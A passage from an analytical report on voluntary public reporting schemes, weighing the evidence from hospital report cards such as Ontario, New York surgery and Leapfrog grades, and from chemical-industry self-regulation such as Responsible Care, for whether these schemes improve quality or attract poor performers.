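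Metcalfe and colleagues concluded that publishing results may make little or no difference to where patients go or how providers perform, but may slightly improve some patient outcomes. These conclusions have low certainty, meaning that further research could easily change them. The finding on performance rests on one study of 82 providers, which is probably the Ontario trial described below.

Other reviewers have been more favourable. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (2016) covered 27 studies, 14 of which found a benefit. Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021) reviewed 45 studies in *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* and found moderate evidence that public reporting improves clinical outcomes. But they called evidence "moderate" whenever more than half of the studies found a significant benefit. This method counts tiny and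 large gains equally, and gives before-and-after comparisons the same weight as randomised trials.

The apparent effect of report cards in Cleveland, Ohio, depends on the comparison. In one of the studies that Prang and colleagues list, the in-hospital death rate after a heart attack fell by 4.1 percentage points, but the death rate after discharge rose by 3.0 points. The total death rate within 30 days fell by only 0.6 points, which could easily have been chance. Another study found that Cleveland's death rate was falling by 0.21 points every six months, compared with 0.18 points in the rest of Ohio.

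Only ten of the 45 studies looked at voluntary reporting, while 19 looked at mandatory reporting. Most of the others compared reporting with no reporting. The best-known schemes differ in whether hospitals could refuse to take part and whether money was involved.

| Scheme | Could a hospital decline? | Were its results public? | Did official payments depend on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario cardiac report cards | Yes | Yes | No |
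| Medicare's Hospital Compare | Yes, but at a cost | Yes | Only on reporting them, in the early years |
| Medicare's Premier demonstration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York heart surgery | No | Yes | No |
| Michigan intensive care | Yes | No | No |
| Matching Michigan, in England | Yes | No | No |

### The Ontario trial

The best test of a voluntary public benchmark without sanctions is a trial in Ontario, reported in *Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care* (Tu, Donovan and colleagues, 2009). The researchers invited all 86 of the province's hospital organisations that treated at least 15 heart attacks a year, and all agreed to take part. They randomly chose 44 to have their results published in January 2004 and 42 to have theirs published in September 2005.

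The report card covered 12 measures of care for heart attacks and six for heart failure, such as whether patients received aspirin within six hours of arrival. Nurses employed by the researchers collected the data from patients' records, so hospitals could not improve their scores by reporting selectively. The early group received its figures privately in October 2003 and had three months to check them before a press conference. The results then appeared in 28 television, 34 radio and 41 newspaper stories, with an estimated audience of more than 12 million people. Tu and colleagues measured care again between April 2004 and March 2005, before the other group's results came out.

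| Result | Published early | Published later | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended heart-attack care given | 57.4% to 65.6% | 56.5% to 63.6% | +1.5 points (−2.2 to 5.1) |
| Recommended heart-failure care given | 54.8% to 54.6% | 51.8% to 53.6% | +0.6 points (−4.5 to 5.7) |
| Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack | 11.7% to 9.8% | 12.2% to 12.2% | −2.5 points (−4.9 to −0.1) |
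| Deaths within a year, heart failure | 32.6% to 30.3% | 33.2% to 32.9% | −2.8 points (−6.0 to 0.5) |

Neither of the trial's two main outcomes, the combined scores for recommended care, improved significantly more in the early group. Some individual measures improved greatly in both groups. In the early group, the share of heart-attack patients who received beta-blockers (drugs that slow the heart) within 12 hours rose from 28% to 74%. In the hospitals whose results were still unpublished, it rose from 32% to 71%. Without this comparison group, an organiser could have credited the report card with the early group's entire gain.

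The lower death rate after heart attacks is harder to interpret. A difference of 2.5 points would be a large benefit, about a fifth of the deaths, but it only just reached statistical significance and was one of many secondary results. Tu and colleagues suggest that many local changes may have added up, such as ten hospitals in the early group letting emergency doctors give clot-dissolving drugs without consulting a specialist. But emergency doctors' share of these decisions rose about as much in the other group (from 69% to 86%) as in the early group (from 64% to 84%), so this change is unlikely to explain the fall in deaths, which may still be real.

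In the early group, 73% of hospitals said they had started at least one project on heart-attack care because of the report, compared with 47% of the others. This matches the Wisconsin experiment, where the clearest effect of publicity was also on hospitals' efforts to improve. The Ontario hospitals chose different problems to work on, so a large improvement at one might not show up in an average across 18 measures. The figures were also three to five years old when they came out, and were published only once.

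Hospitals in the other group that read about their neighbours' results began to prepare before seeing their own, which also made an effect harder to detect. The trial was therefore comparing hospitals whose results had been published with hospitals that knew theirs would be.

Tu and colleagues designed the trial to have an 84% chance of detecting a five-point difference, so it would probably have missed an effect as small as the 2.7-point median for private feedback. The results do make a gain much larger than five points unlikely in the first year or so. Because the early hospitals received private figures as well as publicity, the trial also cannot separate the effects of the two.

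### Medicare and the value of a bonus

Medicare, the American public insurer that mainly covers people over 65, began publishing hospitals' results on a website called Hospital Compare in 2005. Hospitals could refuse to report, and at first many did. HealthExec's *Health Affairs*, a summary of research on the website, links these low rates of reporting to a change in Medicare's payments in 2004. Reporting remained legally voluntary, but from then on hospitals that did not report received a smaller annual increase in their payments. Hospitals that reported poor results still received the full increase.

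Ryan, Nallamothu and Dimick (2012) examined Medicare claims from 2000 to 2008 to see whether deaths within 30 days had fallen faster than earlier trends would predict. Reason's *Medicare's Public Reporting Initiative Fails to Reduce Mortality* quotes their conclusion that reporting led to no reduction beyond existing trends for heart attack and pneumonia, and to a modest one for heart failure. In the estimates reproduced by Prang and colleagues, deaths from heart failure were 3% lower than expected and deaths from heart attack were 1% higher, a difference that could be chance. Prang and colleagues list the pneumonia result as "no effect", but deaths were 7% higher than expected, with a confidence interval of 5% to 9%. These results don't establish that reporting caused the increase in pneumonia deaths or all of the small improvement in heart failure.

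The hospitals' scores for following recommended procedures improved more clearly. In a before-and-after study that Prang and colleagues include, these scores rose by 3.3 points for heart attack, 7.6 for heart failure and 8.8 for pneumonia. Better scores on the published procedures seem to have done little to prevent deaths.

Medicare added death rates to the website in 2008. *Public Reporting of Mortality Rates for Hospitalized Medicare Patients* (2016) compared death rates for the three conditions before and after the change. According to the figures in Prang and colleagues, they fell by 0.23 percentage points a quarter while the website showed only procedures, and by 0.09 points a quarter after it began to show deaths as well. If hospitals respond mainly to what the public can see, the decline might have sped up instead. Hospitals may already have made the easier improvements, but these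 figures show no sign that publishing outcomes helped.

#### Reporting with and without payment

A separate Medicare project, run by the hospital alliance Premier, makes it possible to estimate how much financial incentives add to the effect of publicity. Medicare invited 421 hospitals to join a payment scheme in 2003, according to a summary in the New England Journal of Medicine, which published the main evaluation. The scheme promised a 2% bonus to hospitals in the top tenth after two years. Hospitals at the bottom could eventually face penalties (Custers, Hurley and colleagues, 2008, *Selecting effective incentive structures in health care*).

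In *Public Reporting and Pay for Performance in Hospital Quality Improvement*, Lindenauer and colleagues (2007) compared 207 of the participants with 406 hospitals that reported their results publicly but could not earn the bonus. They tracked ten measures of care for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia over two years. The hospitals that could earn a bonus improved more on every combined score. After adjustment for starting performance and other differences between hospitals, their advantage was 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points.

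Even this may overstate the bonus's effect. The participants had volunteered for the payment scheme and already subscribed to Premier's quality reporting service, so part of their advantage may reflect selection that the adjustment did not remove. The bonuses were also modest. California Healthline's *Study* reports that 115 hospitals shared $8.7 million for the second year, an average of about $76,000 each.

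Among hospitals in the payment scheme, those in the lowest fifth at the start improved by 16.1 points on the ten measures combined, and those in the highest fifth by 1.9. Part of this difference is regression to the mean, and part is that hospitals already near 100% had little room to improve. Still, the larger gains among low performers fit the finding that private feedback works better where performance is low.

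The estimated advantage from paying for results is a few percentage points, about the size of the median gain from private feedback. This is mildly encouraging for voluntary benchmarks without sanctions, because a scheme that cannot pay may give up only a modest further improvement. However, the evidence comes from small bonuses for well-defined procedures, so it is a weak guide to changes that would cost a hospital millions.

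### Heart surgery in New York

Supporters of public reporting cite New York most often. In 1989 it became the first American state to require reports on the results of heart surgery, according to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026). The results of individual surgeons have been public since 1991 (*General practitioners' perceptions of public reporting of institution and individual medicine prescribing*). Hospitals could not decline to report, and the health department that published the figures also regulated the hospitals.

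*Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan and colleagues, 1994) studied operations that route blood around blocked arteries in the heart. Between 1989 and 1992, the risk-adjusted death rate fell 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%.

Risk adjustment is meant to stop a hospital from looking bad merely because its patients are very ill. Statisticians predict how many patients would die given their ages and illnesses, divide the actual number of deaths by the prediction, and multiply the result by the average death rate. In New York, the actual death rate fell by 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. The rest of the 41% fall in the risk-adjusted rate comes from a rise of about a third in patients' predicted risk. Surgeons deserve credit for the full 41% if patients really became that much sicker, but the improvement was closer to 21% if hospitals merely started recording more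 of their patients' illnesses.

#### Trends elsewhere

Death rates after bypass surgery were also falling in other states. Peterson and colleagues (1998) compared Medicare patients in New York with Medicare patients nationwide between 1987 and 1992. Deaths within 30 days fell by 33% in New York and by 19% nationally. If New York would have followed the national trend without its reforms, the reforms account for 14 of the 33 percentage points, or about two-fifths of the fall.

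Even that estimate looks uncertain when New York is compared with Massachusetts. Ghali and colleagues (1997) found that the death rate in Massachusetts fell 30%, from 4.7% in 1990 to 3.3% in 1994. New York probably improved faster than the country as a whole, but at least one state did about as well without publishing report cards.

#### How the hospitals improved

Hospitals' market shares did not change in response to the results, so the improvement did not come from patients moving to better hospitals. The results affected individual surgeons more. In the New York studies listed by Prang and colleagues, surgeons with higher death rates had 7% to 8% lower odds of being chosen, and insurers were less likely to contract with them.

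Some hospitals used the figures to find out what was going wrong. Mark Chassin, the state's former health commissioner, describes in *Achieving and Sustaining Improved Quality* (2002) how St Peter's Hospital in Albany traced its excess deaths to emergency patients, about a quarter of whom were dying. Staff began to stabilise these patients before operating, and the following year none died. The "change" pathway worked as intended here, although a regulator was also watching the hospital.

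#### Avoiding sick patients

A surgeon can also lower a published death rate by declining to operate on patients who are likely to die. Risk adjustment should remove this incentive, but only if it accounts for every risk the surgeon can see.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this behaviour in New York and Pennsylvania, which also published results. They compared elderly Medicare patients in the two states with those elsewhere, before and after the report cards. They judged how ill patients were by hospital spending in the year before treatment, which surgeons could not alter by recording more illnesses. They also followed everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, so that surgeons' choices about whom to operate on could not affect who was in the group.

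After the report cards appeared, patients selected for bypass surgery in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere. More heart-attack patients had surgery, but the increase was mainly among the less ill. Costs rose, and outcomes worsened for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that, at least in the short run, the report cards had done more harm than good. The death rate among surgical patients could still have fallen, because surgeons' figures leave out sick patients who never have the operation.

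The harm may have been greater for some patients than for others. Another study listed by Prang and colleagues found that racial and ethnic gaps in bypass surgery widened by 2.0 to 3.4 percentage points in New York compared with states without report cards.

However, publishing surgeons' names does not always lead them to avoid high-risk patients. Prang and colleagues report that when England published results for individual bowel-cancer surgeons, their patients' predicted risk of death stayed at 2.7%, while deaths within 90 days fell from 2.8% to 2.1%. The study covered planned operations, where surgeons may have less reason to fear an unpredictable death than in emergencies.

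New York's reforms are weak evidence for voluntary schemes because reporting was compulsory and backed by a regulator. The finding that surgeons turned away sick patients to protect their reputations is more relevant, because voluntary public schemes also put reputations at risk.

### Michigan and its English successor

Michigan's intensive care project is often presented as proof that hospitals will improve if they measure themselves. It focused on central venous catheters, tubes that doctors place in a large vein to give drugs and fluids. Bacteria can enter the blood along these tubes and cause fatal infections. Intensive care units joined voluntarily, and their individual results went to the hospitals, not to the public.

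In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (2006), Pronovost and colleagues followed 103 intensive care units, with no comparison group. Within three months, the median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to zero. The mean fell 82%, from 7.7 to 1.4, after 16 to 18 months.

#### What Michigan supplied besides data

Each unit appointed a doctor and a nurse to lead the work. The project taught five precautions: washing hands, covering the patient with sterile drapes, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin when inserting catheters, and removing catheters as soon as possible. Staff put the supplies on a single cart and used a checklist. Nurses had permission to stop a doctor who skipped a step.

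*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) argued that even this list leaves out much of what made the project work. As more units joined, staying out became embarrassing. Regular calls and meetings created a community whose members did not want to let each other down. The leaders persuaded staff to see infections as a problem they could solve, when many had accepted them as unavoidable in intensive care. Monthly infection rates made it difficult for a unit to believe it was doing well when it was not. The leaders made firm demands when persuasion failed.

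In terms of the decision rule, the Michigan project lowered C, the cost of improving, and increased L, what units learned from their peers. It also created reputational pressure among people who knew each other, without publishing anyone's score. This explanation is plausible, but Dixon-Woods and colleagues, including Pronovost, developed it after the project had succeeded. Nobody tested the project's components separately.

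#### What happened in England

England's National Patient Safety Agency tried to repeat the result between 2009 and 2011 with a programme called Matching Michigan. Units joined in stages, so researchers could check whether infections fell faster after a group was trained. Bion and colleagues (2013), in *"Matching Michigan"*, analysed data from 215 units. In adult units, the rate fell from 3.7 to 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days over 20 months.

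Infections fell by 60%, but they were falling before the training began and fell no faster afterwards. Units that joined later improved while they waited. Infections that patients had picked up before reaching intensive care also declined, although the programme did nothing about them. Bion and colleagues concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider improvement in infection control across the NHS.

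That wider improvement came from compulsory measures. In 2004 the government had ordered hospitals to halve bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, and it had also made infection control a legal duty. Evaluators could easily have credited a voluntary programme that started in 2009 with what the compulsory targets had achieved.

For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues observed and interviewed staff in English units. Many staff regarded the programme as another government initiative and believed they were already following its recommendations. Some had good reason to think so, because earlier campaigns had introduced many of the same precautions. The programme greatly changed practice in very few units and made little difference in most. England had copied Michigan's technical precautions and data collection more successfully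 than its sense of shared professional cause.

#### What the English trend does to the claim

Because Michigan had no comparison group, some of its 82% fall may also have been part of a general trend. The English results cannot show how much, because Michigan started from a higher mean rate and improved faster, and England tested a weaker version of the programme on hospitals that had already put much of it into practice.

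Better evidence that the Michigan method can work comes from a trial by Marsteller and colleagues (2012), which randomly assigned 45 American intensive care units to start a similar programme immediately or later. Infections fell much more in the units that started first. The trial tested training, checklists, teamwork and feedback together, so it does not show that an infection benchmark alone would have achieved the same.

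The programme later spread across the United States, where some states required hospitals to publish their infection rates and others let hospitals decide. In the only study reviewed by Prang and colleagues that compared voluntary with mandatory reporting, infection rates fell by 27% in the first six months where publication was voluntary, and by 17% where it had been mandatory for more than a year. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the difference may be due to chance. The units studied had also chosen to join the programme, so the study cannot show whether voluntary publication would have reduced infections in hospitals that did not want to join.

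## Who joins, who stays out and who leaves

One argument in economics implies that nearly every organisation will join a voluntary reporting scheme, including most of the poor performers. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separate versions of it in 1981, both about sellers who know more than buyers about what they are selling. A seller with good news will share it, so buyers who hear nothing should assume the news is bad. That gives a seller with middling news a reason to share it too.

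Suppose four hospitals know what share of their patients receive the recommended drugs: 94% at hospital A, 54% at B, 40% at C and 32% at D. Patients know the four figures but not which hospital each belongs to. Each hospital can publish its true figure at no cost or keep it private, and it publishes if the figure is better than patients would otherwise assume.

| Step | Hospitals still silent | What patients assume about each of them | Who publishes next |
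|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 55% | A |
| 2 | B, C, D | 42% | B |
| 3 | C, D | 36% | C |
| 4 | D | 32% | Nobody |

At first B has no reason to publish, because its 54% is slightly worse than the 55% that patients assume. Once A has published, patients assume 42%, the average of the remaining three, so B is better off publishing too. D never gains by publishing, but patients can work out its result once the other three have published. They end up knowing all four results, although nobody forced the hospitals to reveal them.

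This works only if patients notice which hospitals haven't published. If they still assume that any hospital without a published figure is about average, at 55%, only A publishes. The burden of collecting and publishing the data also has to be small. If a hospital considered it as bad as losing five points in patients' estimation, C would not publish either, along with D, because publishing would raise patients' estimate of C by only four points.

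Patients must also care about the figures. Medicare beneficiaries received report cards on the health plans open to them in 1999 and 2000, and the economist Leemore Dafny found that enrolment responded to the satisfaction scores but not to other measures, such as the share of women who had mammograms. A plan that could choose what to publish would have had little to gain or lose by disclosing its mammography rate, whether good or bad.

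### Heart hospitals and heart surgeons

In 2014 the American College of Cardiology, a professional body for heart specialists, began letting hospitals publish their star ratings from two of its registries. One covers procedures to open narrowed heart arteries, and the other implanted defibrillators, devices that correct dangerous heart rhythms. The ratings range from one to four stars and mostly show whether patients went home with the recommended drugs. Hospitals saw their ratings privately and had 30 days to decide whether to publish them.

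About a third of eligible hospitals had joined the American College of Cardiology's voluntary program by May 2017, nearly three years after its launch. *Hospital Characteristics and Early Enrollment Trends in the American College of Cardiology* (Castro-Dominguez, Curtis and colleagues, 2022) counted 561 participants among 1,747 eligible hospitals. Only four had dropped out after their first year.

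In a similar scheme for heart surgery, the Society of Thoracic Surgeons published its first voluntary ratings in January 2011, and about 44% of eligible surgical programmes joined in the first five years. *The Society of Thoracic Surgeons voluntary public reporting initiative* analysed nine half-yearly periods between 2010 and 2014 and found that participation ranged from 22% to 46%. In both schemes, the participants had better ratings than the hospitals that stayed out.

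| Type of care | Participants with the top rating | Non-participants with the top rating |
|---|---|---|
| Artery procedures | 77% | 44% |
| Defibrillators | 30% | 11% |
| Heart surgery | 23% | 8% |

The cardiology participants were also larger and busier than non-participants, and more of them belonged to universities. After Castro-Dominguez and colleagues adjusted for such differences, hospitals with four stars for artery procedures still had about eight times the odds of joining as those with one or two. The star ratings make the difference in care look larger than it was. On average, participants scored 96% for prescribing the right drugs after these procedures and non-participants scored 92%, while a hospital needs at least 95% to earn the fourth star.

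In the surgeons' scheme, low performers made up 4.5% of the programmes that published their ratings and 13.8% of those that did not. These percentages imply that about five out of six low ratings were not published.

The findings so far fit the disclosure argument, but the 44% in the table does not. Those hospitals had the best possible rating for artery procedures, so by that argument they should have been the first to publish. Castro-Dominguez and colleagues did not ask them why they stayed out, but suggest that some knew little about the scheme or did not trust its methods. A patient who took a hospital's absence as a sign of poor care would often have been wrong.

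Those who join are not always the better performers. Castro-Dominguez and colleagues cite a study of another surgical scheme, run by the American College of Surgeons, in which participation was not linked to performance. In the chemical industry, dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, the industry's own environmental programme.

### Health plans that stopped publishing

An organisation can also join, see its score and leave, as many American health maintenance organisations (HMOs) did in the late 1990s. HMOs are insurers that provide care through their own networks of doctors. They sent results on measures such as vaccination and heart-attack treatment to the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which accredits health plans. A plan could let the NCQA publish its scores or require it to keep them private, and for several years it could be accredited either way.

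For 1997, 447 health plans reported results and 292 allowed publication, according to Relias Media's *NCQA report ranks health plan quality*. The plans that allowed publication did better on every measure, and 58.5% of their patients were very or completely satisfied, compared with 50.4% at the other plans. Cary Sennett, the NCQA's executive vice president, acknowledged that the lowest scorers in its published tables were far from the worst plans in the country.

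*Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure* (McCormick, Himmelstein, Woolhandler and colleagues, 2002) followed individual health plans from year to year. Of the 329 plans that published their quality scores in 1997, 161 (49%) withdrew in 1998. With 130 new plans joining, 292 still published in 1998, and 67 of those (23%) withdrew in 1999. The odds of withdrawing were 3.6 times as high in the worst-scoring third of plans as in the best-scoring third in the first year, and 5.7 times as high in the second. The second estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 2.7 to 17.7), but even its lower end is a large difference.

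Just over half of the plans that withdrew kept sending their scores to the NCQA, so the cost of collecting data does not explain most of these departures. McCormick and colleagues think the most likely reason is that plans knew or feared they would score badly again, and that keeping scores private carried little stigma. They had no direct evidence of what executives were thinking. They also had to judge each plan by its score from the year before. If plans that had since improved tended to stay, the true link between poor care and withdrawal was stronger than the one they measured.

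Employers chose the health plans for many Americans, but they gave plans little reason to publish their scores. Andrew Wiesenthal, a doctor at a Colorado HMO and a member of the NCQA's board, told Relias Media that his plan had better published scores than its main competitors and charged about the same. He thought large employers should have been insisting on offering it to their staff, but they weren't.

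#### What withdrawal does to the average

Health plans that published their results did better than those that didn't, and the NCQA took this as a sign that public reporting was working. It also found that the plans that published improved faster. Selective withdrawal could produce both patterns even if reporting had no effect on care, because plans that got worse would tend to stop publishing.

If all four hospitals publish, their average is 55%. If D then withdraws, the published average rises to 63%, although no hospital's performance has changed. It would rise to 58% even if the other three each got five points worse in the same year.

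McCormick and colleagues warned that published HMO scores could mislead in this way. A few years later, Quality Digest's *Health Care Quality Increases, But Reporting Declines* (2005) described an NCQA report in which average performance among 289 commercial plans improved on 18 of 22 clinical measures while the number of plans reporting publicly fell. Control of high blood pressure, for instance, rose by 4.6 points to 66.8%. Much of the gain may have been real, but to know how much, an evaluator would have to follow the same plans over time, including the ones that left.

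### How Leapfrog recruited most hospitals

The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit founded in 2000 by large employers and other buyers of healthcare, has had much more success at recruiting. It asks hospitals to complete a voluntary survey on safety and quality and publishes the answers. According to its own figures, announced in July (Leapfrog Group, 2026), a record of more than 2,400 hospitals took part, with over 80% of US inpatient beds. The survey started with about 200 hospitals, according to a column by the group's board chair in NJ Spotlight News.

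According to the column, participation grew because some hospitals came to see the value of the data, some were called out by the media for not reporting, and some heard from insurers that they had to report to qualify for quality payments. In its July statement, Leapfrog also credits its "Regional Leaders", coalitions of businesses that press local hospitals to take part. New Jersey, where Leapfrog's board chair runs one of these coalitions, is the only state where every hospital takes part.

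These claims are plausible, but they come from people with an interest in Leapfrog's success, who do not compare places that had strong coalitions or insurers' payments with places that did not. The claim about payments has some outside support, since Medicare also turned to financial incentives when many hospitals declined to report to Hospital Compare.

#### Credit in a popular ranking

There is better evidence that rankings can attract members. In early 2016 the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* announced that hospitals could earn up to three percentage points in its cardiology and heart surgery rankings by joining the cardiologists' and surgeons' public reporting schemes. The cardiology scheme had taken about a year and a half to reach 240 hospitals, and in March, a month after the announcement, it had 376.

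Castro-Dominguez and colleagues had no comparison group, and the scheme was already growing, but such a sudden jump is unlikely to be a coincidence. The magazine rewarded hospitals for taking part, whatever their results, so even a mediocre hospital could gain by joining. Most eligible hospitals still stayed out. Many probably had no chance of being ranked nationally, so three points would have meant little to them.

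#### Grading hospitals that refuse

Leapfrog also graded hospitals that had not agreed to take part. Since 2012 it has published safety grades from A to F, based on its survey and on federal data. It used substitute measures for hospitals that did not complete the survey. In 2024 it began giving some missing answers the lowest possible score. In effect, Leapfrog now lowered hospitals' scores for not answering, instead of relying on patients to infer poor performance from the missing answers.

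Five Florida hospitals owned by the Tenet chain sued Leapfrog and won in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Leapfrog Barred from Grading Five Florida Hospitals* (2026) quotes Judge Donald Middlebrooks's ruling that the method "has no scientific basis, unfairly penalizes nonparticipating hospitals, and misrepresents hospital safety". He also found that the 2024 change had made it "almost impossible" for a hospital that did not take part in the survey to pass, according to Healthcare Dive.

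The cardiology figures support the judge's objection. Hospitals that don't report may be worse on average, but many are good, and a method that gives all of them the lowest score mislabels the good ones. A hospital could avoid the penalty by completing the survey, but a patient who saw an F could not tell that it partly reflected unreported data.

Leapfrog has appealed, arguing that its grades are opinions, which the American constitution protects as free speech. *Leapfrog appeals judge's ruling for South Florida hospitals over safety grades* (WUSF, 2026) reports that the hospitals want Leapfrog to pay $10.5 million in legal fees, and that the judge has put the request on hold until the appeals are over. *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over 'bogus' hospital grades* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general also sued Leapfrog and its chief executive over the failing grades in November.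 Other organisations that grade non-participants, including those whose surveys some AI companies ignore, also have to decide how to score a blank answer.

It is unclear how many hospitals joined the survey to avoid a low grade. About 450 stayed out even when that almost guaranteed a failing grade. Leapfrog announced its record participation in July 2026, four months after the ruling, so hospitals had not left in large numbers once the threat of a low grade was gone. But they may have expected Leapfrog to win its appeal and start grading nonparticipants again.

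#### The missing grades

The ruling covered only five hospitals, but Leapfrog stopped grading every hospital that had not recently completed its survey. Its announcement of the spring grades, *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026), explained that Leapfrog does not change a national programme for individual hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group's latest safety grades have far fewer low scores* (2026) found that the grades had shifted substantially upwards since the previous autumn. Some hospitals may well have become safer, but removing about 450 hospitals that tended to get low grades would have raised the overall grades anyway.

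In the autumn 2026 grades, 35 hospitals received a D and three an F, according to Castro (2026), in *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital*. Together they were 1.6% of graded hospitals. Another 447 hospitals, almost 12 times as many, had no grade. Some of these are probably excellent and some dangerous, but the grades no longer help patients tell which are which.

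## Industry programmes and the threat of regulation behind them

In 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association made its new environmental programme, Responsible Care, a condition of membership. A company could refuse, but it would lose the association's lobbying and other services. The association recruited participants more quickly than the Leapfrog Group did, which spent years persuading hospitals to complete its survey. Even so, in 1996 only about 160 of some 1,500 chemical firms took part, although they owned about a third of the plants.

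Researchers can compare members with the many firms that stayed out. Federal law requires chemical plants above a certain size to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, so the same kind of data exists for both groups.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls also found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could suffer for a competitor's accident.

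The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but no performance targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying by how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association.

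The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes. Expulsion is technically a formal sanction, but the association had never used it, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied mainly on embarrassment among executives and on meetings where the better companies could help the worse ones.

#### Members and non-members compared

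King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by the size of spill that a company must report as an emergency, because the official list included both chlorine gas and food colouring and a total in pounds would have been misleading. The reporting limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant its size in the same branch of the industry, and averaged the results for each firm.

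The firms that joined in 1990 were dirtier than others in the same branches, and more of them worked in dirty branches. They were also larger and better known, which King and Lenox checked by asking business students which company names they recognised. Such firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, and may also have had the most use for the respectability that membership offered.

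After joining Responsible Care, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 units a year, where one unit is roughly the normal spread among similar plants. Over six years, that would add up to about a quarter of a unit. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, but that method estimates the programme's effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. The evidence that the programme slowed members' improvement is therefore weak, and neither method gave any evidence that it sped improvement up.

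King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the launch. From 1990, the annual rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points at non-members and by only about 2 points at members. One possible explanation is that Responsible Care shifted campaigners' attention to companies outside it. If so, the programme reduced pollution at non-members, but a comparison of the two groups would wrongly treat that reduction as evidence against the programme.

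#### Allowing for who joined

A simpler comparison of members' plants with other plants can overstate the effect of Responsible Care, because members' plants started out dirtier, and dirty plants tend to improve faster whether or not they belong to a programme, partly through regression to the mean. In such a comparison, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study, reports that toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants between 1990 and 2000, and by 2.6% a year at other plants.

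To deal with selection, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join Responsible Care that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, if politicians in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up its plant there, Dow has more reason to join. If it does, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join estimates the effect of membership itself. The estimate would be wrong if a cleaner process that Dow developed for New Jersey also made it cheaper to clean up the Louisiana plant. For firms with only one plant, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other predictors of joining, such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

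The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It concludes that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Across all the plants in the study, pollution was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of that decline.

The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. The early version, with 2,735 plants, found no significant effect on pollution per employee, with a confidence interval from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. In both versions, Responsible Care did not reduce its members' pollution by much, if at all.

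King and Lenox describe how an environmental programme might make pollution worse. Once every member displays the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones, so a bad company has less to fear from them. In terms of the decision rule, the badge reduces R, the reputational loss that a company can avoid by improving.

The programme seems to have done better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to accidents at 2,963 plants and found that membership improved safety. Companies may have had their own reasons to take the safety codes seriously, because an explosion stops production and makes the news, while routine emissions usually do neither.

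#### Outside certification

By 2002 the association had decided to change the programme. When King and Lenox's findings attracted press attention that year, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, members also had to hire independent auditors, and all had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007.

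This created a natural test of whether outside checks would make the programme work. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after the change, using non-members to estimate the general trend. Certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents either.

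The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. Certification required a company to have a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but set no level of emissions, as Vidovic and colleagues explained in a 2013 draft. A company could pass with high emissions if its paperwork was in order. These studies are therefore weak evidence about what auditors could achieve by checking performance against a fixed limit.

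### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set much clearer targets in its first big voluntary programme. In 1991 it challenged companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies could choose how to make the cuts. The EPA offered publicity and technical help but could not punish companies that missed the targets.

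Releases fell by more than the targets required. But the EPA measured the fall from 1988, three years before the programme began, so a company could count reductions it had already made.

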